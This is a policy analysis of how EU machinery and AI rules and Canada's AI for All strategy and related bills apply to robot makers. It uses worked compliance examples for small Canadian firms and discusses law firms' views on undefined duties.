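The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most trained models stop changing before a company puts them to use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, suggests that the rule depends on what a system is capable of and not only on when it learns, so it may include these fixed models. The answer makes a large difference to a robot maker:

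| How the robot avoids people | Is an outside assessment necessary? |
|---|---|
| The robot maker builds in a detection model that keeps learning | Yes |
| The robot maker builds in a model that stopped learning before sale | Only if "self-evolving" includes fixed models |
| A supplier sells a fixed model as a separate protective device | Yes, unless "self-evolving" excludes fixed models and the supplier follows harmonised standards that cover every requirement |
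| AI plans the route, but a conventional scanner stops the robot | Not for the robot; the scanner's supplier can avoid one by following harmonised standards |

The meaning of the term also affects the duties that begin in 2028. If a robot with a fixed model needs no outside assessment, it does not meet the second part of the AI Act's test for high-risk AI. Its AI is therefore not high-risk, and the new machinery requirements would not apply to it.

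### Limits and records for robots that learn

Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker of a robot that keeps learning and acts with some autonomy has to design its control system so that:

- the robot does nothing beyond its defined task and movement space
- the robot cannot learn new settings or rules that could create a hazard
- someone can correct the robot at any time to keep it safe
- the system can record data on safety-related decisions, which the maker must have it keep for one year
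- the system can log new versions of safety software for five years after someone uploads them

Records like these could help someone hurt by a robot after a software update, but the regulation requires them only so that a company can prove compliance to the authorities. The injured person would probably still need a court order to see them.

### From classification to CE marking

Suppose a company in Waterloo, Ontario, makes a self-driving cart that carries parts around factories. A trained model uses camera images to detect people and stop the cart, and it keeps learning at each site. The company wants to sell the cart to a German factory in March 2027. It would go through these steps:

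1. Confirm that the Machinery Regulation applies. It does, because the cart is a machine and the sale comes after 20 January 2027. A version specially designed for the military would be exempt, so a company with dual-use products may have to follow the regulation for only some of them.
2. Classify the AI. Its purpose is to prevent collisions, so it has a safety function, and it keeps learning, so it is self-evolving on any reading. The company needs a notified body, and the AI is high-risk.
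3. Assess the risks, including foreseeable ones from the way the cart is meant to change as it learns. For example, a model that sees the same few workers every day might become worse at recognizing a visitor in a wheelchair. The company could test each new version on the same set of recorded scenes and reject any version that detects people later than the previous one did.
4. Design the cart to meet the rules for autonomous mobile machines. It must either detect people and obstacles or work in an enclosed area, and the risk assessment may call for both. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a supervisor monitor it remotely, stop or restart it, and move it to a safe position. The cart must not run when that function is off.
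5. Prepare the technical file and choose a form of assessment. The notified body can examine a sample cart, approve the company's whole quality system or check each cart individually. Approval of the quality system may suit a company that updates its software often.
6. Sign a declaration that the cart meets EU requirements and attach the CE mark, which tells buyers and inspectors the same thing. The notified body's number goes beside the mark.

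Step 5 is difficult because there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. Companies may also use standards written for the AI Act once the EU recognizes them. Until then, they have to persuade the notified body with their own test results.

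The regulation covers digital changes to the cart as well as physical ones. The German factory could therefore become legally responsible as the manufacturer if it later retrained the cart's AI model in a way the maker had not planned, and the new hazard required extra protective devices tied into the safety controls.

The Waterloo company could avoid much of this work by letting the AI choose routes and using a conventional laser scanner to stop the cart. It could then do its own assessment of the cart. The rules therefore give companies a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. That is sensible while trained systems are hard to test, but it could delay the use of a camera system that recognizes dangers a scanner misses, such as a person leaning over from a platform above the scanner's beam.

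### Objections from machine makers

According to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, industry representatives asked the Commission in September 2025 to delay the rule on self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after it finished its official guidance on them. The request covered machinery in general and did not mention robots.

The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) argues that companies, regulators and notified bodies would all interpret the rule differently. It says that because safety is part of a machine's basic architecture, a company that guesses wrong may have to redesign the machine, not just redo the paperwork. It also asks for the regulation's cybersecurity requirements to take effect at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act, almost 11 months later.

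The EU's July 2026 amendments did not grant the delay for AI, so the rules for self-evolving systems still start in January 2027. In April, the European Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules and was giving priority to the missing standards, according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC expected to publish the main cybersecurity standard in October, three months before the rules begin.

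The signatories' complaint about unclear rules has held up. In November 2026, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of the official guide, none of which covers AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafting group had still not fully approved its text on that subject. The official guide will not be legally binding in any case.

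There is less evidence on costs. The September request mentions lower costs as a benefit of delay but gives no figures. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned of "major cost increases" if companies had to adapt their products twice, first to the Machinery Regulation and then to the Cyber Resilience Act.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those estimates covered AI in general and predate the final rules, so they are a weak guide to the cost of proving that a learning robot is safe. A late assessment may hurt a small company more than the fee does, because the company can't sell the robot in Europe until the notified body has finished.

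## Which new duties has Canada announced, and how far are they defined?

Canada's plans are less advanced than the European rules, which have gaps but specify when they start and which machines need an outside assessment. In AI for All, the government announced seven measures to make AI safer or easier to trust. Two of them, on privacy and online safety, are now bills before Parliament. These bills could apply to robots that film people or talk to them, but neither covers how robots move, which is the main danger in a factory.

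The government committed more firmly to some measures than to others. It "will introduce" online safety laws and "will create" a certification program, but it will only "work on" AI transparency. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists six of the seven measures as key actions. The seventh, incident reporting, appears only in the surrounding text.

A company that calls Canada's AI rules undefined could mean any of these:

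- An undefined duty is binding, or will be, but nobody has written the details. For example, the online safety bill would regulate chatbots with a "significant number of users" and let the cabinet choose the number.
- A voluntary scheme is one that a company can ignore without breaking the law, though its customers may care.
- An absent duty is one that no law, bill or promise contains. For example, Canada doesn't require an outside body to test the AI in a factory robot, and the government hasn't promised such a rule in the strategy.

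A company can prepare for an undefined duty by following the bill and commenting on draft regulations. Even where there is no new duty, it still has to follow the general law on negligence and workplace safety.

### The privacy bill

The government promised to "modernize consumer privacy legislation" by recognizing a fundamental right to privacy, protecting children's information and giving people more control over their data. Eleven days later, on 15 June 2026, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the current federal privacy rules for businesses with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act.

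In July, the bill's official page, Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), listed no activity after first reading. In mid-September, the bill was still waiting for the fall session, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). Even if Parliament passes it, the law will probably not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

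The Government of Canada (2026) promised businesses "clearer rules" when it announced the bill, and some parts are specific. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, the regulator would be a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and $25 million or 5% for certain offences. The fixed amounts matter most for a small robot maker, since a company with $6 million in revenue could in theory face a penalty larger than its yearly sales.

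A maker of home robots that receives recordings from customers' homes would almost certainly have to comply with the bill, because it collects them in the course of business. Another law firm, Hicks Morley, writes in *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) that the bill would give companies new responsibilities for protecting and deleting personal information. Deletion could be difficult for a company that trains its navigation AI on these recordings, because it can't easily remove what a model has learned from a video, even after erasing the video itself.

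It is less clear whether the bill would cover a warehouse robot that films workers. Hicks Morley describes the bill's scope as similar to that of PIPEDA, which covers employees only in federally regulated businesses. If the new law does the same, a railway would have to follow it when its robots film staff, but an ordinary Ontario warehouse would not.

The robot's maker might have to comply even in the Ontario warehouse. If the maker collects the footage to improve its products, it has its own commercial purpose, and the workers filmed aren't its employees.

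The bill would also require organizations to disclose their use of automated decision systems. Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the threshold for disclosure is worded differently from the previous bill's. A robot that scores workers' speed to help a manager decide whom to promote is more likely to meet any such threshold than one that only steers around people. But in an ordinary warehouse, the law might not cover even the scoring robot, because of the limit on employee data.

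The bill doesn't include a successor to AIDA. For a factory robot that records nobody, it would change nothing.

### Robots that talk

The government also promised online safety laws and said it would ensure that "interactions with chatbots are safe". It introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. As of 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to move on to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

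A home robot that talks could count as a chatbot under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), but only if it meets all five parts of the bill's definition.

| Part of the definition | Companion robot with an online AI model | Vacuum that obeys spoken commands |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates over the internet | Yes | Often |
| The public can use it on a website or through an application | Yes, if owners can also chat with it on a phone; otherwise arguable | Arguable |
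| Gives adaptive, human-like responses in conversation | Yes | Probably not |
| Can simulate a lasting human-like relationship | Yes | No |
| Produces responses that its developer did not fully determine | Yes | Not if it has a fixed set of replies |

The word "application" is the hardest to interpret. The drafters probably had phone apps in mind. If an owner can talk to a companion robot only by standing near it, the maker could argue that no publicly accessible application is involved. The regulator could answer that the robot's software is such an application. A robot that runs its AI model on its own hardware might not be covered either, because it may not communicate over the internet at all.

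The relationship test depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker sells it for. If a vacuum maker added a general-purpose chatbot so that owners could give vaguer orders, the vacuum could also play the part of a friend. A factory robot that takes spoken instructions would almost certainly fall outside the definition, since the public can't use it.

The main duties would apply to a service that meets the definition only if it had enough users to pass the threshold or the cabinet designated it because it poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada. The cabinet could exempt systems that serve only certain purposes. It could also decide how to count users, which matters for a robot with one account that talks to a family of five. A company below the threshold could still have to give the new Digital Safety Commission information about its number of users.

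Many robot makers will probably rent their language models from AI companies. The duties fall on whoever "operates" the service, but the bill's definition of an operator doesn't make clear whether that is the robot maker or the AI company.

An operator of a regulated chatbot would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves in certain harmful ways
- take measures to intervene when a user is in crisis
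- add design features to protect children, which regulations would specify
- keep records and submit a digital safety plan to the Commission

The seven categories of harmful content, which include content that foments hatred and content that induces a child to self-harm, all concern what people see, read or hear. The new law would apply if a regulated companion robot encouraged a teenager to stop eating, but consumer product safety law would apply instead if the robot fell on the teenager and caused an injury.

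The bill leaves many duties undefined. Law professor Michael Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that during the House debate, MPs defended leaving dozens of key issues to regulations, and one claimed the alternative was a 1,500-page bill. Leaving some details to regulations is reasonable, because a user threshold written into an act could soon be out of date. But a company designing a companion robot now can't tell from the bill whether it will need a safety plan or which features it must add for children.

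As a partial remedy, Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary proposed to the committee that the act itself list subjects that safety plans must cover, including "addictive design", according to MediaPolicy.ca. Her proposal is about social media, but a similar list for chatbots would help makers of companion robots.

The law could later cover an app that controls a robot but doesn't hold conversations, as an "online service". The cabinet could add a category of online services only if the Commission had studied them and found a significant risk of harm to children. Apps for toy robots are a plausible candidate.

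### Police access to data

The Lawful Access Act, Bill C-22, could affect companies that store data from robots, though it isn't one of the strategy's promises. It would let police compel disclosure of a subscriber's identity on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than the current one. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June, after committee review of its clauses was limited to 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026).

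Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House with amendments. The House must deal with those amendments before the bill can become law. Senators had voted down a proposal to protect providers from having to decrypt information or weaken encryption. A Senate committee had earlier kept the rules requiring providers to retain metadata (data about communications, such as their time and destination) but added a "necessary and proportionate" requirement, according to Geist (2026) in *Doubling Down on Metadata*.

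The effect on robotics depends on which companies count as providers. A company that runs accounts and stores encrypted video for home robots has good reason to check whether it counts, much more than one that sells robot arms to factories and holds no customer data.

### Labels for AI-generated content

The government's promise to work on transparency includes watermarking, which means putting a marker into AI-generated content so that people or software can recognize it. The strategy doesn't make clear whether the government would require companies to do this or only encourage it.

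Bill C-34 would require operators of regulated social media services to label synthetic content, such as an AI-generated video that viewers could mistake for a real recording. This duty would not fall on robot makers, but if one posted an AI-generated video of its humanoid folding laundry, the platform would have to label it. The label would be useful to customers and investors.

Watermarks have little to do with movement, which is a robot's main output. The owner of a home robot may also want to know whether a person is operating it remotely and watching through its cameras. The transparency promise doesn't address this, because it is about telling people when they are dealing with AI.

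### Reports of AI incidents

The government writes that "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents and system operations" helps people make informed choices, but it doesn't follow this with an action, so it has arguably not announced a duty yet. The strategy doesn't specify who would report, what would count as an incident or who would receive the reports.

A national system for AI incidents could catch problems that the existing duties to report product incidents and workplace injuries miss. Suppose the same camera model fails to recognize kneeling workers at factories in three provinces, and a separate scanner stops the robot each time. Because nobody gets hurt, the factories may not have to report the failures, and no authority sees the pattern.

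Bill C-34 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when operators should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that suggests someone may kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines could apply if a user described such a plan to a regulated companion robot, but they would not apply to a malfunction in the robot itself.

### The Canada Trusted AI Certification program

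The government will create this program "to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products in the marketplace". That is all the detail the strategy gives, and it leaves a robot maker with basic questions:

- **Scope.** An "AI product" could be a language model, an app or a complete robot. A certificate for the AI in a self-driving cart would tell a buyer little about whether the cart's brakes work.
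- **Criteria.** "Trustworthy" could refer to privacy, bias, cybersecurity, physical safety or several of these. A home robot could be very secure and still be dangerous on stairs.
- **Assessor.** Makers might assess their own products, or a public agency or private laboratory might do it.
- **Cost.** The fee may matter less than the testing, especially if a company has to repeat the tests after each software update.
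- **Legal effect.** It isn't clear whether certification would help a company show that it had complied with any law.
- **Funding and purchasing.** The government hasn't said in the strategy whether companies will need a certificate to get federal money or contracts.

The program is voluntary as worded, but it could become hard to avoid. If federal departments decided to buy only certified AI, a company that sells them inspection robots would need the certificate even if the law didn't require it. A court might also accept certification as some evidence of reasonable care, as it can with compliance with a technical standard, but a certificate about privacy would be weak evidence in a case about a hand crushed by a robot.

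"In the marketplace" suggests a label for shoppers, which would be more useful for home robots than for industrial ones. A factory usually buys through an integrator, who can already work from CSA Z434. The label could even mislead factory buyers who take "trusted AI" to mean that the whole robot cell is safe.

### Standards and the AI Safety Institute

The government also promised to renew funding for the AI program of the Standards Council of Canada, a federal body that accredits organizations to test and certify products. The strategy gives no amount, but it connects the funding with "standards-based AI testing, certification, interoperability, and global market access". The certification program may therefore get a published standard and accredited bodies that check products against it, although the government doesn't explicitly link that program to the Standards Council funding.

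This funding could matter more to industrial robotics than the certification label. CSA Z434 provides little guidance on behaviour learned from data, so a standard for testing systems that detect people would help integrators directly. It could also help exporters if European assessors accepted Canadian test results. Like Z434, any such standard would be voluntary until a law or contract required it.

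In 2025, Canada published a standard on accessible and equitable AI, which the strategy describes as the world's first. In the strategy, the government says it will "promote" the standard but does not promise to make it compulsory. A maker of voice-controlled robots could use it to check that people with speech impairments can give commands.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, will get $50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. The strategy doesn't set a period for spending the money. It also doesn't require companies to submit their models, and it doesn't give the institute power to keep a product off the market.

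The institute could still be useful to robotics if it evaluates foundation models that control robots, because one weakness in such a model could affect machines from many companies. But evaluating the model alone would not show that a particular robot is safe.

### The promises side by side

The table also includes the Lawful Access Act, which is not part of the strategy.

| Promise | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to robots | What remains undefined |
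|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer privacy law | Bill C-36 | Introduced in June; awaiting the fall session in mid-September | High for home robots with cameras; less certain for robots that film workers | Start date; how the rules apply to particular robots |
| Online safety law | Bill C-34 | In House committee; amendments due in the new year | Possible for companion robots; almost none for factory robots | User threshold, exemptions, design features |
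| AI transparency and watermarking | Policy promise; Bill C-34 for labels on social media | Promise has no date; bill in committee | Low, apart from promotional videos | Whether wider labelling will be compulsory |
| Incident monitoring and reporting | A sentence in the strategy | No specific action promised there | Potentially high | Who reports what, and to whom |
| Canada Trusted AI Certification | Program, voluntary on its wording | Announced in June without a launch date | Probably highest for home robots | Scope, criteria, assessor, cost, legal effect, link to funding and purchasing |
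| Standards Council's AI program | Renewed funding for voluntary standards | Announced in June without an amount | High if it leads to tests for learned behaviour | Amount and choice of standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million for research and evaluation | Announced in June without a spending period | Indirect, through foundation models | Which models it will evaluate |
| Lawful access (not in the strategy) | Bill C-22 | Passed by the Senate on 3 December; back in the House | Possible for companies that store users' data | Which robot companies, if any, count as providers |

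## Do undefined duties leave robotics companies uncertain how to comply?

The government has not announced what its AI certification program will test or whether companies will have to report AI incidents. Several Canadian law firms warn that gaps like these leave businesses without clear guidance on how to comply. They are partly right about robotics, but most of the legal questions that could cost a robot maker money existed before AI for All, and no AI statute would fully settle them. The strategy itself created uncertainty mostly about the conditions attached to public funding and contracts.

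### MLT Aikins' argument

Of these firms, MLT Aikins has written most directly about robots. It set out its views in two 2026 articles that first appeared on the website Autonomy Global. The first came out in March, before the strategy, and the second, *Smart machines, real risks*, doesn't mention AI for All. The articles therefore make a general argument about robots and rules, which runs roughly as follows:

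1. Companies increasingly connect robots to their networks and to cloud services, so a fault or a break-in can stop production and lead to investigations, insurance questions and contract disputes.
2. When something goes wrong, regulators, courts, insurers and customers compare the company's conduct with published standards and frameworks, including ones that don't bind it.
3. The number of these documents keeps growing, and they overlap and occasionally conflict.
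4. Engineers become unsure which ones to follow, and practices start to vary within the company, which increases the risk.
5. Tasks, floor layouts and software also change, so safeguards that were good enough at installation may not stay that way.
6. Companies should therefore set their own rules for AI, document their decisions and bring in expert advisers early.

The argument depends heavily on voluntary standards being used as benchmarks. Canadian courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care, so one can affect a lawsuit before any legislature adopts it. If only binding rules mattered, a company could ignore an undefined duty until someone defined it. MLT Aikins adds that more detailed guidance makes it harder for a company to say that it didn't foresee an accident. That is plausible, although the guidance also makes it easier for the company to find out what to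 do.

The claim about conflict has less support. The March article lists seven standards for robots and machinery but doesn't identify two that contradict each other. Several are designed to fit together. CSA Z434 adopts ISO 10218, and the American standard closely follows it. A better example is Alberta, where the law still requires employers to follow the 2003 edition of CSA Z434 while customers and insurers may expect the 2026 edition.

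MLT Aikins says the uncertainty it warns about arises when a company has no deliberate method for interpreting the rules and documenting its choices. On this view, companies can reduce much of that uncertainty without waiting for Parliament.

Under the approach described in the second article, a company would define what it counts as AI, ban certain uses and review each new system before deployment. It would train managers, engineers and ordinary users differently, and keep records of each system's design, training data, test results and known limitations. MLT Aikins suggests following voluntary frameworks, including Canada's code of conduct on responsible AI and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization.

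The firm cites AI developers to show that good governance can mean holding a product back. In 2026, Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to its Mythos model. OpenAI delayed a model in 2025 because it wouldn't be able to undo any harm once it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. No detailed rule required either decision. A robot maker is in an easier position because it can try a new machine at one customer's site and take it back if the trial goes badly.

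### The firm's interest in the answer

MLT Aikins sells advice on this subject. The March article calls experienced advisers "a force multiplier", and the second article ends by promoting the firm's AI team. Other firms have the same commercial interest. BLG's *Canada’s new AI for All strategy* (2026) ends by offering help, and Durell and colleagues, four lawyers at Miller Thomson, tell businesses to work with legal counsel to manage risk.

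They may still be right, since lawyers hear about compliance problems that companies don't discuss in public. But neither MLT Aikins article names a robotics company that delayed or dropped a product because it couldn't tell what the law required. A few such cases would make the argument much stronger.

In Statistics Canada's 2022 survey, robot users ranked regulation last among their obstacles, which gives the argument little support. But the survey left out companies that never bought a robot, so it can't show how many lost interest because of unclear rules.

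### Too few rules or too many?

While MLT Aikins worries about a large number of overlapping benchmarks, Durell and colleagues are concerned about a lack of rules. They write that AI for All introduces "a compliance vacuum" rather than a crisis, because businesses must interpret its principles and build internal controls without a clear template. They expect rules to arrive eventually, which may force companies to change what they have built.

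The concern about undefined duties applies poorly to robotics because AI for All is not law, so a company can't break it by misreading one of its principles. Workplace safety law requires factories to keep workers away from dangerous moving parts, regardless of the strategy's statements about trust. The principles could still become important if officials turn them into conditions for funding or certification.

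BLG takes nearly the opposite view. It writes that the government has "distributed" the compliance burden across existing laws rather than deferred it, and that this can make compliance more complex because a company has to keep track of several laws. On this view, companies have to find the existing rules that apply to them rather than wait for new ones.

BLG is closer to the truth for robots, but a robot maker following its advice would start with the wrong laws. BLG tells organizations to check their AI against privacy, human rights and consumer protection law. It doesn't discuss workplace safety law or negligence, which matter most when a machine can hit someone.

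Human rights law applies to some robots. BLG points out that an AI system that produces discriminatory results can break the law even if nobody intended or understood the discrimination. If a warehouse robot recorded how quickly each worker loaded it, and a manager used those records to choose whom to dismiss, a worker with a disability might have a claim even if the software treated everyone alike.

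BLG also expects legal conditions to reach companies through federal programs and contracts before they appear in legislation. It gives examples for health, energy and even finance, which is not a priority sector, but none for manufacturing. This reflects how few conditions and how little money the government has attached to robotics so far.

DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) lists the questions that the strategy left open:

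- what the privacy and online safety bills would contain, and when they would arrive
- how the government would regulate large AI companies
- when it would carry out its plans, and who would answer for them
- how it would deal with AI's effects on employment
- what environmental safeguards would apply to new data centres

None of these is specific to robots. The government has since introduced both bills, but many of their details are still undecided. If it is unclear who is responsible, a robotics company may not know which office to ask about certification.

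DLA Piper also warns companies not to wait for new laws. It reports that complaints under the federal privacy law more than doubled in the latest year, according to the privacy commissioner, and that the commissioner is already applying existing powers to AI. A robot maker that waits for new privacy rules could therefore face action under the current law.

### The case that companies already know enough

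The argument that undefined duties leave companies uncertain how to comply is weaker for robotics than for most uses of AI, because robot makers can follow detailed engineering standards such as CSA Z434 and ISO 3691-4. A company that wants to show that its hiring software is fair has much less guidance.

Even without an AI statute, a robot maker knows from negligence law that it should design its machines carefully, test them and warn customers about dangers. It can't know in advance exactly what a judge will consider careful enough, but makers of ladders and forklifts face the same uncertainty. Negligence law leaves part of the judgment to the court because nobody can list every careless act beforehand.

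An AI statute would not remove that uncertainty. In *Ryan v. Victoria*, following federal rules did not protect the railways from liability. Similarly, a company that complied with a detailed AI law could still lose a lawsuit if it had ignored an obvious danger. Critics of undefined duties therefore tend to overstate how much certainty defined duties would provide.

Defining the duties also risks setting the wrong requirements. Durell and colleagues therefore see some logic in the government's approach, which avoids committing companies to standards that the technology may soon outgrow. Alberta, for example, relies on the 2003 edition of CSA Z434.

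Early rules don't always bring stability. The European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules before those rules took effect, so robot makers that had planned for them had to change their plans. Canadian companies that prepared for AIDA were preparing for a bill that never became law.

DLA Piper reports that many in the technology industry criticized AIDA as potentially stricter than the European act, so defined rules were not all the industry wanted. According to Mondaq's summary of an interview, the lawyer Max Jarvie believes the government left the gap deliberately, to keep Canada competitive while dealing with more pressing harms. He accepts that this is a trade-off.

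These are good arguments against a hurried AI law for robots, but they don't justify leaving everything as it is. Alberta's problem comes more from failing to update a rule than from adopting one too early. Ontario's regulation refers to "current applicable standards", which allows for newer editions. A Canadian rule could similarly require robots to detect people reliably and leave the test method to a standard that experts revise every few years.

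The reply is weakest for robots whose safety depends on learned behaviour, because this technology is the newest and CSA Z434 gives its makers little guidance.

Flexible duties also burden small companies more. A large manufacturer can assign AI to its existing compliance department. In a company with 40 employees, one full-time compliance employee is 2.5% of the staff and may be an engineer who would otherwise be improving the robot.

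### A test on a small robot maker

The imaginary Montreal company with 40 employees that makes warehouse robots is a useful test. Suppose its robots use AI to choose their routes and a conventional laser scanner to stop when someone is in the way. The company sells to factories in Quebec and hopes to win federal contracts. It would have questions like these:

| Question | Answer in December 2026 | Did the strategy create the uncertainty? |
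|---|---|---|
| **Clear today** | | |
| Does the robot's AI need a licence before the company can sell it in Canada? | No | None to resolve |
| Which safety standard fits the robot? | ISO 3691-4 for the mobile base; CSA Z434 for an industrial arm, if it has one | None to resolve |
| Is safety only the customer's responsibility? | No, Quebec law also prohibits selling unsafe equipment | None to resolve |
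| Must the company warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale? | Yes | None to resolve |
| Would the online safety bill cover the robot as a chatbot? | Almost certainly not | None to resolve |
| **For a court to judge** | | |
| Is it enough to meet the standard? | It helps, but doesn't guarantee a successful defence | No |
| Did the company test a software update well enough? | Depends on the update, the risk and the tests available | No |
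| Could anyone have discovered the defect when the company supplied the robot? | Depends on what experts knew at the time | No |
| Who pays if a hacker takes control of the robot? | Depends on how carefully the maker, software supplier and customer acted | No |
| **Waiting for a rule or standard** | | |
| How reliably must a trained camera system detect people? | No Canadian robot rule gives a figure | No |
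| How will the new federal privacy law treat the robot's recordings? | The bill has not passed | Partly; reform was already under discussion |
| Will federal buyers or funders ask for an AI certificate? | Unknown | Yes |
| Will the company have to report near misses caused by AI? | No general duty yet | Yes |
| Will new federal programs restrict where it stores data? | Unknown | Yes, at least in part |

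The company already has the answers it needs to design, test and sell its robot. The questions for a court are more worrying, because a wrong guess could lead to a large claim, but all of them would exist without the strategy.

Suppose the company changes its route-planning software, and the new version sends robots past a blind doorway to save time. A visitor steps out and a robot hits them before it can stop. Under Quebec law, the visitor would not have to prove that the company was careless.

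The company would point to its scanner and test results. The visitor's lawyer would ask whether the company had repeated the tests on the new routes. Nobody can be sure how a judge would decide, but a competent engineer would know beforehand that a robot taking new routes may meet people in new places, so repeating the tests is a fairly obvious precaution.

MLT Aikins' warning applies much better if the company removes the scanner to save money and relies on cameras alone. It then has to decide how often the system may fail to detect someone. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, a robot that passes 100 people a day would miss someone every 100 days on average. The company could reduce the danger by making the robot slower or lighter, but no Canadian rule for warehouse robots specifies how reliable the cameras must be.

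That uncertainty is real and could discourage a careful company from using a better system. It also predates AI for All.

### What the strategy added

The certification program is the clearest source of new uncertainty. Its scope and cost are still open questions, and BLG asks whether certified companies will get a "safe harbour", meaning some protection from regulators. The law firm BCF expects the program to create two tiers of AI products.

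The Montreal company can't budget for a certificate yet. A one-time $10,000 certificate would be a nuisance. If every software update needed one and the company released an update each month, it would pay $120,000 a year, or 2% of its $6 million revenue.

BLG expects federal programs and buyers to ask where a company stores its training data, where it trains and hosts its models, and which contracts and countries' laws control access to them. A company that uses an American cloud service might have to move some of its data to qualify for a contract. It could switch to a Canadian service now, but it would be paying to meet a requirement that may never be imposed.

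Incident reporting is a smaller problem for now, because the strategy mentions it but doesn't commit to requiring it. The company could start recording near misses anyway, since it would want to know about recurring problems even if no regulator required reports.

AI for All also removed some uncertainty, because robot makers no longer have to guess whether AIDA would treat their products as high-impact. A later government could write another AI law, but a small company has little reason to prepare for AIDA's categories.

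Much of the work that would prepare the company for new rules is also useful now. The company can record which software version each robot runs, save test results, and keep sensor data from collisions and sudden stops. Those records would help it investigate an accident, answer a customer's questions and defend itself in court. They would probably help with certification as well, though the program may not accept them.

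Good records can also hurt the company. If they show that engineers reported a dangerous fault and managers released the robot anyway, an injured person's lawyer will use them. A company should still keep them, because it can't fix a pattern of failures it doesn't know about.

### Rented robots and foreign software

The law firms look at rules from the perspective of companies that have to comply, while Leah Davis and AJung Moon, who study robots and AI at McGill University in Montreal, take the perspective of people who depend on robots. In *The Danger of “Rosie the Rental”* (2026), they worry that customers may own a robot's body but only rent the software that makes it work.

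Davis and Moon give the example of a company that supplies a live-in caregiver, then triples the monthly price and says the caregiver may use only a partner company's appliances. A family that depends on the caregiver can't easily leave. They think robot companies could treat customers this way, since some already market household robots by subscription. Customers might also lose the right to repair or resell the robot, or to keep using it after the company ends support.

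The robot maker may not be in control either. Many companies use foundation models to help consumer robots understand speech, recognize objects and plan what to do. A few foreign companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supply most of these models. If a supplier raises its prices or withdraws access, the robot maker may have to charge customers more or stop offering the robot.

Suppose the Montreal company adds a foreign model so that workers can give its robots spoken orders. If the supplier retires the model, the robots should still move and stop safely, as long as those functions run on the robots themselves. But a customer that has organized its storeroom around spoken orders could lose days of work. If the robots also need the model to plan their routes, they may not be able to go anywhere.

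A change in the model could be a safety problem even if the service never stops. The robot maker might test one version, and the supplier might then replace it with another that interprets "put it by the door" differently. Davis and Moon point out that companies often can't see how a supplier built or trained its model, yet may be legally responsible when their robot hurts someone. The Montreal company could ask for advance notice of changes and the right to keep using an older version, but a business with 40 employees has little bargaining power with a global AI supplier.

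Davis and Moon object that AI for All doesn't explicitly acknowledge this ownership problem. The strategy does aim to reduce Canada's dependence on foreign technology, mainly through computing capacity, data and support for Canadian AI companies. But if a hospital's delivery robots depend on a foreign company's model, a Canadian data centre would help only if that company let the model run there.

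This objection is more about a missing duty than an undefined one, so clearer definitions of the government's planned duties would not resolve it. The strategy doesn't promise a rule requiring robot companies to support their machines for a minimum time, give notice before removing a function or let customers keep the last working version.

Renting also has advantages. Davis and Moon accept that subscriptions can lower the initial cost and pay for regular updates. A small factory that can't get a federal loan for a $200,000 robot might be able to rent one. The customer gives up some control by renting, but Ontario requires a company that rents equipment to a workplace to keep it in good condition. A rule about notice and support would protect such a customer better than a ban on renting.

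Canadian companies may be less exposed to these risks than their foreign competitors. Davis and Moon report that the Canadian robotics firms they spoke to over the past year largely shared a strong "safety-first culture". The firms used well-tested machine learning techniques developed locally, not foundation models. Davis and Moon don't say how many firms they spoke to or how they chose them, so the finding may not hold for the whole industry. For example, Sanctuary AI, which works on humanoid robots, and Waabi, which works on self-driving trucks, have strong reasons to use newer kinds of AI.

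If the finding is right, most of these firms don't yet face the hardest compliance problem, proving that a robot is safe when its maker can't fully examine the AI inside it. They may have avoided foundation models partly because nobody has a reliable way to test the finished robot. If so, the lack of accepted tests is already affecting what Canadian companies build, and may be keeping some unsafe robots off the market. Davis and Moon worry that careful companies will come under pressure to adopt the newer models as their competitors do.
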